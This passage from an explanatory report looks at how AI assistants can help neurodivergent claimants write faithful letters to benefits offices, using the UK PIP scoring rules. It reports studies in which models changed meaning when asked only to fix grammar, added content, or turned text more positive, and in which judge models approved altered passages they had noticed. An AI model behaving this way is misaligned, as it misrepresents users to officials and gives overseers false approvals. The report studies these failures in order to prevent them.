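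### Making questions easier to answer

"What would you like this letter to achieve?" sounds helpful, but it leaves the user to work out what the possible answers are. Anna had a similar difficulty at her tribunal. The assistant can make its question more specific by listing the likely meanings:

> Which is closest to what you mean by "Why are you asking again?"
>
> A. I want to know the reason.
> B. I'm unhappy that they asked again.
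> C. Both.
> D. I don't want to send this part.
> E. Something else, or I'm not sure.

The assistant may need to ask whether the user wants to make a formal complaint or just mention that they are unhappy, but only if the user chooses B or C.

*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025), a training program for neurotypical people, uses a similar idea. It pairs sentences that people often misunderstand with two interpretations. For example, "I don't like your idea at all" could be a neutral opinion or harsh criticism. Users chat with a simulated character who is direct and literal, and who asks for clarification when a message is unclear. The 12 neurotypical people who tried it better understood afterward how autistic people may interpret language. An assistant could use the same pairing to show a direct writer how an official might take a sentence, without suggesting that the writer's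 wording was wrong.

Seeing another explanation may change how people judge a difficult exchange. In *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026), 30 neurotypical adults talked to a simulated autistic partner who was upset about a change to pizza night. Half of them also saw the partner's stress level, an explanation of what might be causing it, and suggestions for what to say. That half became slightly less inclined to blame autistic people for communication problems, while the other half became slightly more inclined to. The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effects of the other two features, and no autistic people took part. Neither program has tested what happens when an assistant asks neurodivergent users about their own drafts.

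Lists of options can also cause trouble. The optician's question about two lenses was closed, and the patient still found it stressful. A user choosing between A and B may likewise assume that one must be correct, so the list needs "both" and "I'm not sure". Questions about daily life often need "it varies" as well, to avoid the problem Sakura had with the PIP form.

A list can also lead someone to say something they don't mean. If the assistant asks "Is cooking too difficult for you on most days?", an anxious claimant may agree to something stronger than they would have written. When asking about facts, the assistant shouldn't hint at which answer would help the claim. A better question is "Was it also about four days in seven last year?", with "yes", "no" and "I don't remember" as the options. Without the last option, a user who doesn't remember may guess, and the guess would go into an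 official record.

The right format depends on the person. Five options may be too much reading for some dyslexic users, who might prefer to hear them read aloud or to see only the two most likely meanings, with space for another answer. Someone with ADHD may lose momentum if the assistant asks a question before showing a draft. The assistant could instead write the draft first, mark the uncertain sentence and put the question beside it. If the user stops there, they still have most of a letter. These suggestions are based on difficulties that people report, and nobody seems to have tested them.

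Showing two versions of the uncertain sentence can work better than describing the difference between them, because the user can see what the office would read. The assistant should show only that sentence, since two complete letters that differ in one line are tiring to compare. Offering two versions works for tone and purpose but is risky for facts, because a user might choose the version that sounds more convincing instead of the one that is true.

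The assistant should also keep track of what the user has already told it. Asking again how often the sister has to phone would repeat what the user objected to in the office's form. To check something, the assistant can say what it has understood and what is missing: "You wrote that you don't eat about four days in seven unless your sister phones. I'm asking about last year because the office may compare the two forms."

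When a user skips the question, the assistant can leave "Why are you asking again?" as it is and tell the user that an official might read it as a complaint.

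## Rewriting the user's message for an institution

If the user chooses "I want to know the reason" as the meaning of "Why are you asking again?", the assistant can turn the example draft into a message to send. The message has to convey what the user means and address what the office must decide under its own rules. The assistant can list the facts and requests, match each one to one of those decisions, put them in order, adjust the tone, and leave a gap wherever the user gave no information. Nobody seems to have tested these steps together.

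### Facts and requests in the draft

As with the office's letter, the list comes before any rewording.

| Words in the draft | What they are | What the rewrite must keep |
|---|---|---|
| "I can cook pasta." | A fact about cooking | That the user can do this, and that they mentioned only pasta |
| "About four days in seven I don't eat unless my sister phones." | A fact about eating | "About", the number, "unless" and the phone calls |
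| "I told you this last year." | A fact about earlier contact | "This", unless the user explains what it covers |
| "Why are you asking again?" | A request | That the user wants a reason |

Suppose the benefit in the invented letter is the British benefit PIP, which scores preparing food and eating as separate activities. The sentence about pasta concerns preparing food, and the one about the sister concerns eating. An assistant that reads the whole draft as an answer about cooking will put the user's main difficulty under the wrong heading. The request for a reason is not evidence about either activity, so it can go in a covering note.

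### Why four days in seven can decide a claim

For each activity, the office chooses a descriptor, a statement of what the claimant can do or what help they need, and each descriptor is worth a set number of points. Under *The Social Security (Personal Independence Payment) Regulations 2013*, a descriptor applies if the claimant meets it on over 50% of the days in the required period. *ADM Chapter P2*, the official guidance for PIP decision-makers, gives this period as a qualifying three months plus the nine months ahead. If two descriptors for the same activity each pass the 50% test, the one with more points counts. A claimant needs eight points across the daily living activities for the standard rate and 12 for the enhanced rate.

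The word "often" could describe four days a week or three, but the difference can decide whether the user gets anything for daily living. Needing prompting to eat is worth four points, and the user must need it on at least 183 days a year. Four days a week is about 209 days a year, and three is about 156. Suppose the user already has four points from other daily living activities, and the office accepts the sister's calls as prompting. At four days a week, the user reaches eight points and gets the standard rate, but at three they stay on four points and get nothing for daily living.

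The margin is also narrow. Someone whose weeks alternate between three and four bad days has them on exactly 50% of days, which isn't enough. The user wrote "about" because they were estimating, so the assistant would do better to suggest that they note for a few weeks which days they needed the call than to drop the word to make the claim look safer. The assistant can ask for this count before explaining the threshold, so that knowing the threshold doesn't influence the count.

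A vague number could change the result of an example in the guidance. For about one to two weeks a month, arthritis stops a man called John from preparing and cooking food, which is worth eight points. For about 16 other weeks of the year, he needs supervision or assistance to cook because of multiple sclerosis, which is worth four. Neither descriptor covers half the year alone, but together they do, so the office applies whichever covers more days. The guidance gives John the eight points and the standard rate. This is correct if the arthritis stops him for a week and a half each month, or 18 weeks a year. If it stops him for one week a month, the total is only 12 weeks, so the four-point descriptor applies and John gets no award on these facts.

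Tribunals can paraphrase the rule loosely too. In a decision on BAILII, a free database of British and Irish judgments, an Upper Tribunal judge considered a lower tribunal's statement that certain facts applied "for more than 50% of the time". The judge noted that this did not quite match the regulation, which is about applying descriptors to the facts. The user's number therefore has to refer to the days when they need a call to eat, not the days when they generally feel bad.

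The regulation also counts days, not hours. On rightsnet, a site for welfare-rights advisers, Craven and Kent (2016) discussed claimants who have problems on four days out of seven but not all day. Kent reported a judge's view that a day counts if the claimant meets a descriptor for more than a trivial part of it. A forum post is a weak source for a point of law, but if Kent is right, an assistant that changes "four days in seven" to "about half the time" could lose the user their award.

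The rule was still in force in early December 2026, but how officials apply it may change. The Timms Review (2026), the first full review of PIP, proposed in September that the form and the assessment should capture fluctuating conditions better. It also proposed reusing information so that claimants don't have to repeat it, which would help with the complaint in the invented draft. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' summary of 24 November, *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the government has so far committed only to a fast-track route for severe conditions and fewer unnecessary award reviews. It plans to respond to the other recommendations later.

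### Rewriting the answer about food

Each of these rewrites might look like an improvement on the user's sentences about food.

| Rewrite | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "I cannot cook." | It is false, because the user can cook pasta. |
| "I find cooking challenging." | It loses the number and the phone calls, and moves the difficulty from eating to cooking. |
| "I often don't eat unless my sister phones." | "Often" could mean two days a week or six. |
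| "Most days I don't eat unless my sister phones." | It loses the number, and it rules out a true figure just under half, which "about four" allows. |
| "I don't eat on 57% of days." | It makes an estimate look like a measurement and leaves out the calls. |
| "I need prompting to eat on over 50% of days." | It gives the conclusion that the office has to reach, without the facts that support it. |

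"I find cooking challenging" is probably the easiest faulty rewrite to miss because it sounds measured and professional, but an official can't tell from it how often the user has difficulty or what help they need. "I cannot cook" is worse because it makes the user responsible for a false statement on an official form. An assistant that knows the scoring could end up writing it, since "cannot prepare and cook food" is worth eight points.

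A faithful version needs few changes:

> I can cook pasta, but about four days in seven I don't eat unless my sister phones. I told you this last year. Please tell me why you are asking again.

If the form has a separate space for each activity, the assistant has to divide the answer:

> Preparing food: I can cook pasta.
>
> Eating and drinking: About four days in seven I don't eat unless my sister phones. I told you this last year.
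>
> Covering note: Please tell me why you are asking about eating again.

Reordering sentences can change their meaning even when the wording stays the same. An assistant might move the sentence about the sister to the top because it is the strongest evidence, and put the sentence about pasta later. "I told you this last year" would then follow "I can cook pasta", and "this" would seem to refer to the pasta. The divided version avoids this problem by keeping the two sentences about eating together.

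When adjusting the tone, the assistant should soften the request but not the evidence. "Please tell me why you are asking again" asks for the same thing as the user's question and is less likely to sound like a rebuke. "I sometimes struggle a little with meals" is polite but changes the claim. The assistant should also leave out "I apologise for raising this" and "I appreciate how busy you are", because the user expressed neither feeling. Models tend to find fault with blunt writers, so an assistant may soften the message more than the user wants. The user can always keep the original question.

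### Leaving gaps as gaps

An office assessing whether someone can prepare food needs to know more than "I can cook pasta." According to *ADM Chapter P2*, a claimant counts as able to do an activity only if they can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as they reasonably need to, and in no more than twice the longest time a person without the condition would normally take. The food bank charity Trussell (2026) asks a similar question about a person who can cook a meal one evening: "how often, how safely and with what support?"

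The guidance gives the example of Julie, who can cook a simple meal but sometimes cuts or burns herself and serves chicken that is still pink. Her sister usually has to be in the kitchen. The decision-maker concludes that Julie needs supervision to cook safely. If Julie had written only "I can cook a simple meal", her answer would have been true but would have omitted everything that earned her points.

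An assistant could easily fill the gap in an example like this by writing "I can cook pasta, but I need supervision to do so safely". That fits a descriptor, but the user has given no evidence for it and might cook pasta well. The assistant should ask whether anything goes wrong when they cook, and leave the point out if the user doesn't know.

The draft also doesn't say what happens on days when the sister doesn't phone, or whether the user expects the problem to continue for the next nine months. Since "this" is ambiguous, the assistant can't turn "I told you this last year" into "about four days in seven for over a year". The assistant should put questions about these points after the draft rather than in brackets inside it, because a tired user might send the draft with the brackets still in it. If the user doesn't want to answer now, the assistant can say which points the office may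 ask about later.

Some people will still want a person to help them with these questions. The Timms Review proposed an advocacy service for claimants who struggle to explain the effects of their condition.

### An experiment with 100 writers

Models often change a message far more than the faithful version above does. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this. The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they chose. Of those 55, 28 were light users who generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who refused to generate any. The researchers counted the other 27 as heavy users.

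Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay argued for the claim, argued against it or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the group without AI. A benefit claimant could have a similar problem if an assistant rewrote a clear description of a difficulty as "some days are harder than others".

The experiment doesn't show that the model caused the whole increase. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write, and some of them would have written neutral essays anyway. The light users' essays were similar in most respects to those of the group without AI, which fits either explanation.

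Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote without AI, and found writing about as difficult. A user's satisfaction with a letter is therefore weak evidence that it still says what they meant. The essays written with the model also had about half as many pronouns, which Abdulhai and colleagues interpret as a move away from first-person experience. Such a shift matters more in a benefit claim than in an essay about money, because the claimant's personal experience may be the main evidence.

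### Revisions by students and by models

An assistant often revises an existing draft, and the paper's next experiment is closer to that task. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and then revised the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

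The researchers measured changes in meaning with an embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts texts into long lists of numbers that tend to be similar when the texts have similar content. They then reduced each list to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the essays differ most, and plotted every essay before and after revision. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, into an area of the plot that had contained no student essays. A second embedding model, from Google, gave similar results.

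When the researchers asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, whereas the students typically changed each type of word by less than 5%. The models also used more emotional language, both positive and negative.

An AI assistant can change a user's argument even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. When asked to revise the grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, but it kept the conclusion that America was not ready. It also removed "perhaps" and added a point about production costs that the student had not made in that passage.

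However, such reversals do not appear typical of grammar edits. Measured with MiniLM, the average shift after a grammar edit was about 0.04 to 0.05 for the Google and OpenAI models. After an edit the researchers call "minimal", it was about 0.23 to 0.35 across the three models. But the instruction for that edit was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the essay's length but not the number of changes. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a user asks for as few changes as possible.

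Grammar edits produced larger shifts when the models also received the expert comments, which included advice on improving the content. With the Google embedding model, the shifts were 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments, and 0.033 and 0.042 with them for the two models whose figures are available for comparison. A user who asks an assistant to "fix the grammar and make it stronger" is giving it a similar mix of instructions.

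Embeddings are an imprecise measure of meaning. An embedding model may place "I can cook" and "I cannot cook" close together because they share a topic and most of their words. A text's embedding can also move a long way when only its style has changed. Reducing each embedding to two numbers discards more detail. The plots are good evidence that the models revised more heavily and more uniformly than the students did, but they can't show how many essays ended up with a different conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of such changes but don't count them.

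The paper also compares scientific peer reviews written by people and by AI, and finds that the two sets emphasise different criteria. The AI reviews have no human drafts to compare with, so this comparison can't show whether the AI departed from what the reviewers meant.

### Rewriting posts in an autistic or neurotypical voice

None of those essays was an autistic person's account of their own life. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, came closer by using 2,120 sentences from Reddit discussions about autism. They told models to rewrite each sentence twice, once as an autistic person talking to other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person talking to other neurotypical people, keeping the meaning but adapting the voice. After excluding invalid output, they had 13,274 pairs from seven models.

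A program classified each sentence as negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers combined the label with the program's confidence into a score from −1 to 1. In both voices, the rewrites scored about 0.30 higher on average than the originals. The autistic versions became very slightly more positive than the neurotypical ones, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. The autistic versions shared slightly fewer words with the originals, though both versions stayed about equally close to the original meaning, as measured by embeddings.

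Some of the output was useless. Mistral NeMo often wrote only "Rewritten Sentence:" in the autistic condition, although it could produce a sensible neurotypical version. Dolphin Mistral invented content and context, yet its rewrites scored well on automatic measures of similarity. Gemma 3 and the larger of two DeepSeek models described the task instead of doing it. The prompt told the models to explain their reasoning and save the results in an Excel file, which Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge may have caused some of the commentary.

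These failures make the change in tone harder to interpret. If a model replaces an angry sentence with an empty heading, the score rises only because the heading is neutral, and some of the 0.30 increase may come from output like this. The sentences also came from a collection built for detecting anti-autistic language, so they included hostile remarks, and some of the writers may not have been autistic.

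The ten models in the wider study were small and open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The largest had 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. Leading assistants in late 2026 are far more capable and are unlikely to return a blank heading when a user asks for help with a letter. The shift towards a more positive tone is more likely to remain a problem, since Abdulhai and colleagues also found more positive language in revisions by better models. An assistant that changes "I don't eat unless my sister phones" to "I manage well with my sister's support" makes the sentence more cheerful but removes most of the evidence.

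### Why rewrites drift

One likely cause is the way companies train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. A rater usually did not write the original message, so they can judge whether a rewrite is clear and pleasant more easily than whether it expresses what the writer meant. This training could therefore favour confident, polished prose over an odd but accurate phrase.

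Abdulhai and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation. Rizvi and colleagues are more definite and blame safety training that reflects majority preferences. Neither study tested the explanation by comparing the same model before and after such training. Rizvi's team found that failures were more closely related to training method than to model size, but they tested only seven models, with one or two per method. One of the Dolphin models, which their developer tuned to be "uncensored", also fits the theory poorly because it invented content while applying stereotypes of autistic and neurotypical readers.

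Drift also has simpler causes. A model asked to revise a letter usually generates the whole text again, so it has to reproduce even the sentences a human editor would simply leave alone. A request to "improve" the draft also invites changes. Unless the assistant has been told the share-of-days rule, it may treat "about four days in seven" as a clumsy way of writing "often".

### Prompts and edit limits

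Rizvi and colleagues tried several prompting methods for classifying sentences but used a single template for the rewrites, so they did not test whether better instructions would make a rewrite more faithful. Their conclusion that better prompts can't fix the problem may still be true of knowledge the models lack, such as what a phrase means within an autistic community.

The student essays give more reason for optimism, because the models changed much less when the researchers asked only for grammar. Studies of medical and scientific text also found that telling a model which details to preserve reduced errors, though many remained. A user could try a narrow instruction such as this:

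> Correct the spelling and grammar. Keep every number, and keep words such as "about", "can" and "unless". Don't add reasons, feelings or apologies. If something is missing, ask me about it after the text.

The user could ask for a new order and a different tone in separate requests, so that each change is easier to see. The assistant should compare each result with the original list of facts, since repeated rewording can add errors. No published trial seems to have tested this instruction, or anything similar, with neurodivergent claimants.

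Limiting how many words the assistant may change doesn't reliably protect meaning. In the invented 27-word draft, changing "can" to "can't" alters less than 4% of the words but makes a true statement false. The faithful version adds four words and swaps two, so a 10% limit would reject it and allow the false statement.

Limiting which words the assistant may change makes more sense. The user or the assistant could mark "can cook pasta", "about four days in seven" and "unless my sister phones" as fixed, and a program could copy those phrases into the final text without sending them through the model again. The assistant could still add "but" or soften the final question. But fixed phrases can still end up in a misleading sentence. "Until recently, about four days in seven I didn't eat unless my sister phoned" keeps the number but suggests the problem has ended, and the office might then stop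 the payments.

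## Checking a rewrite against the original

Even if a program protects the phrase "about four days in seven", the assistant can change its meaning by putting "until recently" in front of it, so the rewrite still needs checking. Several automatic checks compare two texts, and an assistant could run them before showing the user a rewrite. The error to worry about most is a false approval, in which a checker passes a rewrite that changes the meaning.

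### Word overlap

The simplest checks count shared words. ROUGE is a family of such scores, which researchers developed for judging summaries. In one common version, if two texts have *a* and *b* words and share *m* of them, the score is

2*m* / (*a* + *b*),

which runs from 0 to 1. "I can cook pasta" and "I cannot cook pasta" share three of their four words and score 0.75. "Pasta is a dish I am able to make" means almost the same as the first sentence but shares only "I" and "pasta" with it, so that pair scores 0.31.

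The problem gets worse in longer texts. For the whole invented draft, the version that changes "can" to "can't" scores 0.96 and the faithful version scores 0.93, so a checker that chose the higher score would pick the false version.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for texts. For two lists *u* and *v* with *n* numbers each, it is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

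where ‖*u*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *u*. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, one for cooking, one for the speaker's abilities, and one for whether the sentence is positive or negative. "I can cook pasta" might be (5, 4, 1) and "I cannot cook pasta" (5, 4, −1). The top of the formula is then 25 + 16 − 1 = 40, the bottom is 42, and the similarity is 0.95. It is high because the embeddings differ only in the third number, which is small. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear labels, but they can behave the same way. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that a common definition of similarity depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

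*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a grant notice stating that more funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check in a working AI system meant to catch rewritten instructions that had drifted from the originals. The check raised an alarm if the similarity between the two fell below 0.60. It approved all 15 faithful rewrites, but also all 56 rewrites with changed meanings, including one that turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The scores were least useful for detecting changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should", both of which matter in an official letter.

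Frias's explanation is that reversing an instruction usually takes one word, while restating it faithfully replaces most of its words. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, some better embedding models could usually tell them apart. But the best cut-off varied with the amount of overlap, and a better model did not make the check work on ordinary rewrites. The test sets were small, and only one person labelled them.

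### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model estimates whether one text must be true if another is. This test comes closest to the definition of a faithful rewrite. If the source entails the rewrite, the rewrite allows every situation in *S*. If the rewrite also entails the source, then *R* = *S*. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) uses this two-way test to filter out paraphrases that change the meaning.

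Checking whether the original and the rewrite each follow from the other also helps to identify the error. If the rewrite follows from the original but the original does not follow from the rewrite, the rewrite is too weak, as when "sometimes" replaces "about four days in seven". The rewrite is too strong if only the reverse holds, as when "about four days in seven" becomes "four days in seven".

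*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that the models can treat an accusation as a fact, or an event someone expected as one that happened. A model with that weakness might accept that "will stop your payments" follows from "may stop your payments". Frias also tried an entailment model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 on the first set of texts but only 0.53 on a set written separately.

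Entailment models also give low scores when one text has more detail than the other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired short and long correct answers to 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gave the year he published his book. The average two-way entailment score was only 0.29. Such low scores are a nuisance when marking quiz answers, but an extra date in an official letter is an added claim that a checker should flag. A bigger gap for this purpose is requests, which need a separate check because a question like "Why are you asking again?" is neither true nor false.

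### Questions about both texts

A checker can also write questions about the original, answer them from both the original and the rewrite, and compare the answers. For example, the answer to "How often do you need your sister to phone before you eat?" is "about four days in seven" in the invented draft but "often" in a vague rewrite. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) applies this method to translations. A model wrote two or three questions about each English text, then answered them from the original and from the Spanish translation, which a program had translated back into English.

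This method can only find changes that the questions cover. Some questions should come from the rewrite, because questions drawn only from the original won't cover an apology that the assistant added.

### A second model as judge

The most flexible check is to give both texts to a second language model and ask whether they mean the same thing. Belem and colleagues used a judge model this way to measure changes in certainty, and their precautions are worth copying. They hid which text was the original and ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the two verdicts were opposite, they counted the pair as a tie. The judge should be given both texts together, because older programs that rated each text separately scored nearly everything as highly certain and missed the shifts.

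Human judgments are also an imperfect standard for these judges. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, asked four language-technology researchers to judge rewrites of 282 scientific claims. The researchers considered 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the originals, but often disagreed about which ones were not. In one rewrite, an instruction to sound cautious had changed an exact "46.6%" to "approximately 46.6%". Some readers would call that change harmless, while others would say it adds doubt about a known figure.

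### Kaliutau's audit of four judges

A changed word is easy to find when it is the only change. In an audit on 24 and 25 November 2026, Kaliutau tested whether judge models would still flag a changed word when the surrounding text had also changed.

The audit used 80 passages of scientific and general prose written by language models, each with one planted change. Forty changes affected certainty, 29 affected frequency or quantity (such as "some streams" becoming "all streams"), and 11 affected precision (such as "roughly" becoming "exactly"). Four judge models assessed each altered passage in three conditions. In the first, the planted change was the only change. In the second, Gemma 4 31B had reworded all the other sentences but copied the altered one exactly. In the third, the judges saw the same reworded passages, with instructions to check every fact, qualification, negation, frequency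 and causal claim, and to reject changes in certainty even if the gist matched.

The judges should have rejected every altered passage. The table shows how many they approved.

| Judge model | Only the planted change | Other sentences reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
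| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Most totals are below 80 because some calls to the models failed. Among passages with a verdict in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. The checklist then cut them by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. Five of these eight comparisons missed standards that Kaliutau had set in advance, mostly because of missing verdicts, but none of the results would have reversed, whatever those verdicts had been.

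Some judges noticed the change and approved it anyway. One source passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the altered version when this was the only change, but approved it when the passage was also reworded, calling the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded text and cited the change in frequency. The checklist may work partly by specifying which differences count, as well as where to look.

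One annotator chose the planted changes, and one model, Gemma, did all the rewording. Gemma often changed other things by accident, so a judge with the checklist may sometimes have rejected a passage because of those changes instead of the planted one. Gemma was also one of the judges, and the most lenient. Bias toward its own rewording can't fully explain this, because it also approved the most passages in the first condition, where it had reworded nothing. All four judges were smaller or cheaper than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

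The audit's most important gap is that it doesn't show how many good rewrites the checklist rejects. Each judge also saw a version of the passage with only the heading changed, which it should have accepted, and one that denied the source, which it should have rejected. The judges rejected every denial and accepted nearly all the heading changes. But no judge saw a faithful rewording, so a judge that rejected everything reworded would still have had a perfect score in the last column. GLM rejected eight of 77 heading changes with the checklist and four of 78 without it, a small sign that the checklist may lead to more wrong rejections.

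If the checklist rejects too many good rewrites, a tired user might soon ignore all its warnings. Suppose 10 of every 100 rewrites contain a changed commitment, and the checklist rejects all 10 but also rejects a fifth of the 90 good ones. Then 18 of its 28 warnings would be false.

The audit also suggests that an assistant should change as little of a draft as possible, because a judge model and the user then have fewer differences to examine.

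### A checklist for official letters

Kaliutau's checklist was for general prose. For official correspondence, the assistant could check eight things: who acts, what they must do, by when, how often, how much, how certain it is, on what condition, and what the writer is asking for. It should note all eight for the original before reading the rewrite, so that the rewrite doesn't influence how it reads the original.

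Suppose an assistant had turned the invented draft into this:

> I am able to prepare simple meals, but I may often go without food unless a family member contacts me. I reported this last year and would appreciate confirmation that you have it on file. I will return the completed form by 14 March.

The message is polite and keeps the gist, but it fails most of the checks.

| Check | Draft | Rewrite | Result |
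|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The user's sister | "A family member" | Vaguer |
| Duty | None | The user will return the form | Added promise |
| Deadline | None | 14 March | Added promise |
| Frequency | "About four days in seven" | "Often" | Number lost |
| Amount | "Pasta" | "Simple meals" | Claims a wider ability |
| Certainty | Stated as a fact | "May" | Weaker |
| Condition | "Unless my sister phones" | "Unless a family member contacts me" | Mostly kept |
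| Request | A reason for asking again | Confirmation of last year's report | Different request |

The empty rows reveal what the rewrite added. The office wants the form by 14 March, but the user hasn't promised to meet that date and may still need to ask for more time. The phrase "simple meals" is also risky, because the PIP test for preparing food is about cooking a simple meal. The faithful version from the previous section passes all eight checks. When the assistant is explaining the office's letter to the user instead, the rows for duty, deadline and certainty matter most.

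The list misses some errors, such as an unwanted apology or a reordering that makes "this" refer to the pasta. The assistant should therefore also check that each sentence of the rewrite corresponds to something in the original, and that words such as "this" still refer to the same thing. Models may be fairly good at spotting additions. In *Beyond the Chat* (2023), GPT-4 labelled its own suggested edits according to whether they added new information, and its labels matched a manual check in 97.5% of 200 cases. But those edits were to holiday emails, and a new tourist attraction is easier to spot than a new promise. Nobody seems to have tested the eight-item list.

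### How well people check AI edits

The user is in principle the best judge of the final message, because only they know whether "about four days in seven" is true and whether they wanted to include a reason or an apology. But studies of people reviewing AI text suggest that reviewers miss many problems.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs about political issues and to edit AI versions until these reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. The AI versions made the writers seem more extreme and confident in their views, more optimistic and less angry. The effect was smaller but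 still present when the AI had rewritten a full paragraph rather than worked from a rating or bullet points.

A writer who leaves a paragraph unchanged may not have missed anything. In just over half the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words. They also had little at stake, and someone whose income depends on a letter may read it more carefully. Still, most writers objected to the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme, but accepted paragraphs that tended to do this. When the researchers used a selection method that roughly halved the effect, writers liked the results less, preferring the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

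Professional readers miss errors too. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. An Epocrates summary reports that the doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. If the assistant deletes the mention of the sister's phone calls, the remaining sentence may look correct.

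No published study seems to have measured how well people with ADHD, autism or dyslexia notice when an AI edit changes the meaning of a text. Some, such as the autistic women who checked every questionnaire item carefully, may do better than the people in these studies. Others may find it hard to compare two long texts because they read slowly or have limited attention.

### Helping the user check

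A general warning probably won't help. Röttger and colleagues showed some writers a notice that AI tends to change how their opinions come across, and it made no reliable difference to how often they edited or preferred the AI text. Specific warnings have done better. In *Beyond the Chat*, 35 people customised travel emails with a chatbot set up to make some false suggestions. Without help, participants kept out 23.4% of the false edits. When the program marked each edit that added unverified information and offered searches to check it, they kept out 43.5%. A separate review of the finished email raised the share prevented or detected to 73%. Participants seem to have done these tasks in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The errors also concerned tourist destinations rather than the writer's own life.

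An assistant could likewise show the user only the changes that affect a commitment, with the old and new words side by side. For the faulty message above, it might write:

> You wrote "about four days in seven". The new version has "often". Do you want to keep your number?  
> You didn't promise a date. In the new version, you promise the form by 14 March. Should I remove this promise?  
> You asked why they are asking again. In the new version, you ask them to confirm last year's report. Should I change it back?

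Tracked changes are less useful after heavy rewriting because they mark almost every word, including harmless changes. The assistant should list omissions separately, since highlighting in the rewrite can't show phrases that were removed.

Another option is to have a model that hasn't seen the draft restate the rewrite in plain words. It could say, "You can cook simple meals. You promise to return the form by 14 March." The user can then object without having to interpret formal prose. In *Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools* (2024), some non-native English speakers worried that AI paraphrases had altered their meaning, and five checked by translating the suggestions back into their first language.

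Ki and colleagues tested this idea with 73 English speakers who had to decide whether Spanish translations they couldn't read well were safe to share. People who saw the translation translated back into English made the right decision 71.6% of the time. With a table of questions and answers about both texts, they were right 76.5% of the time, though this difference could be chance. Accuracy was 69.3% with an AI explanation of the translation's quality and 64.7% with the errors highlighted. With most of these aids, people were better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones.

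People using the AI explanation also switched from a right decision to a wrong one more often than people using the question table (13.3% of cases against 7.8%), though they rated the explanation just as helpful. An assistant's assurance that "the meaning is unchanged" may therefore be a poor substitute for showing the user both texts. The study is only a rough guide, though, because a user checking their own draft can read both versions. A model that reads the rewrite back may also change the meaning again.

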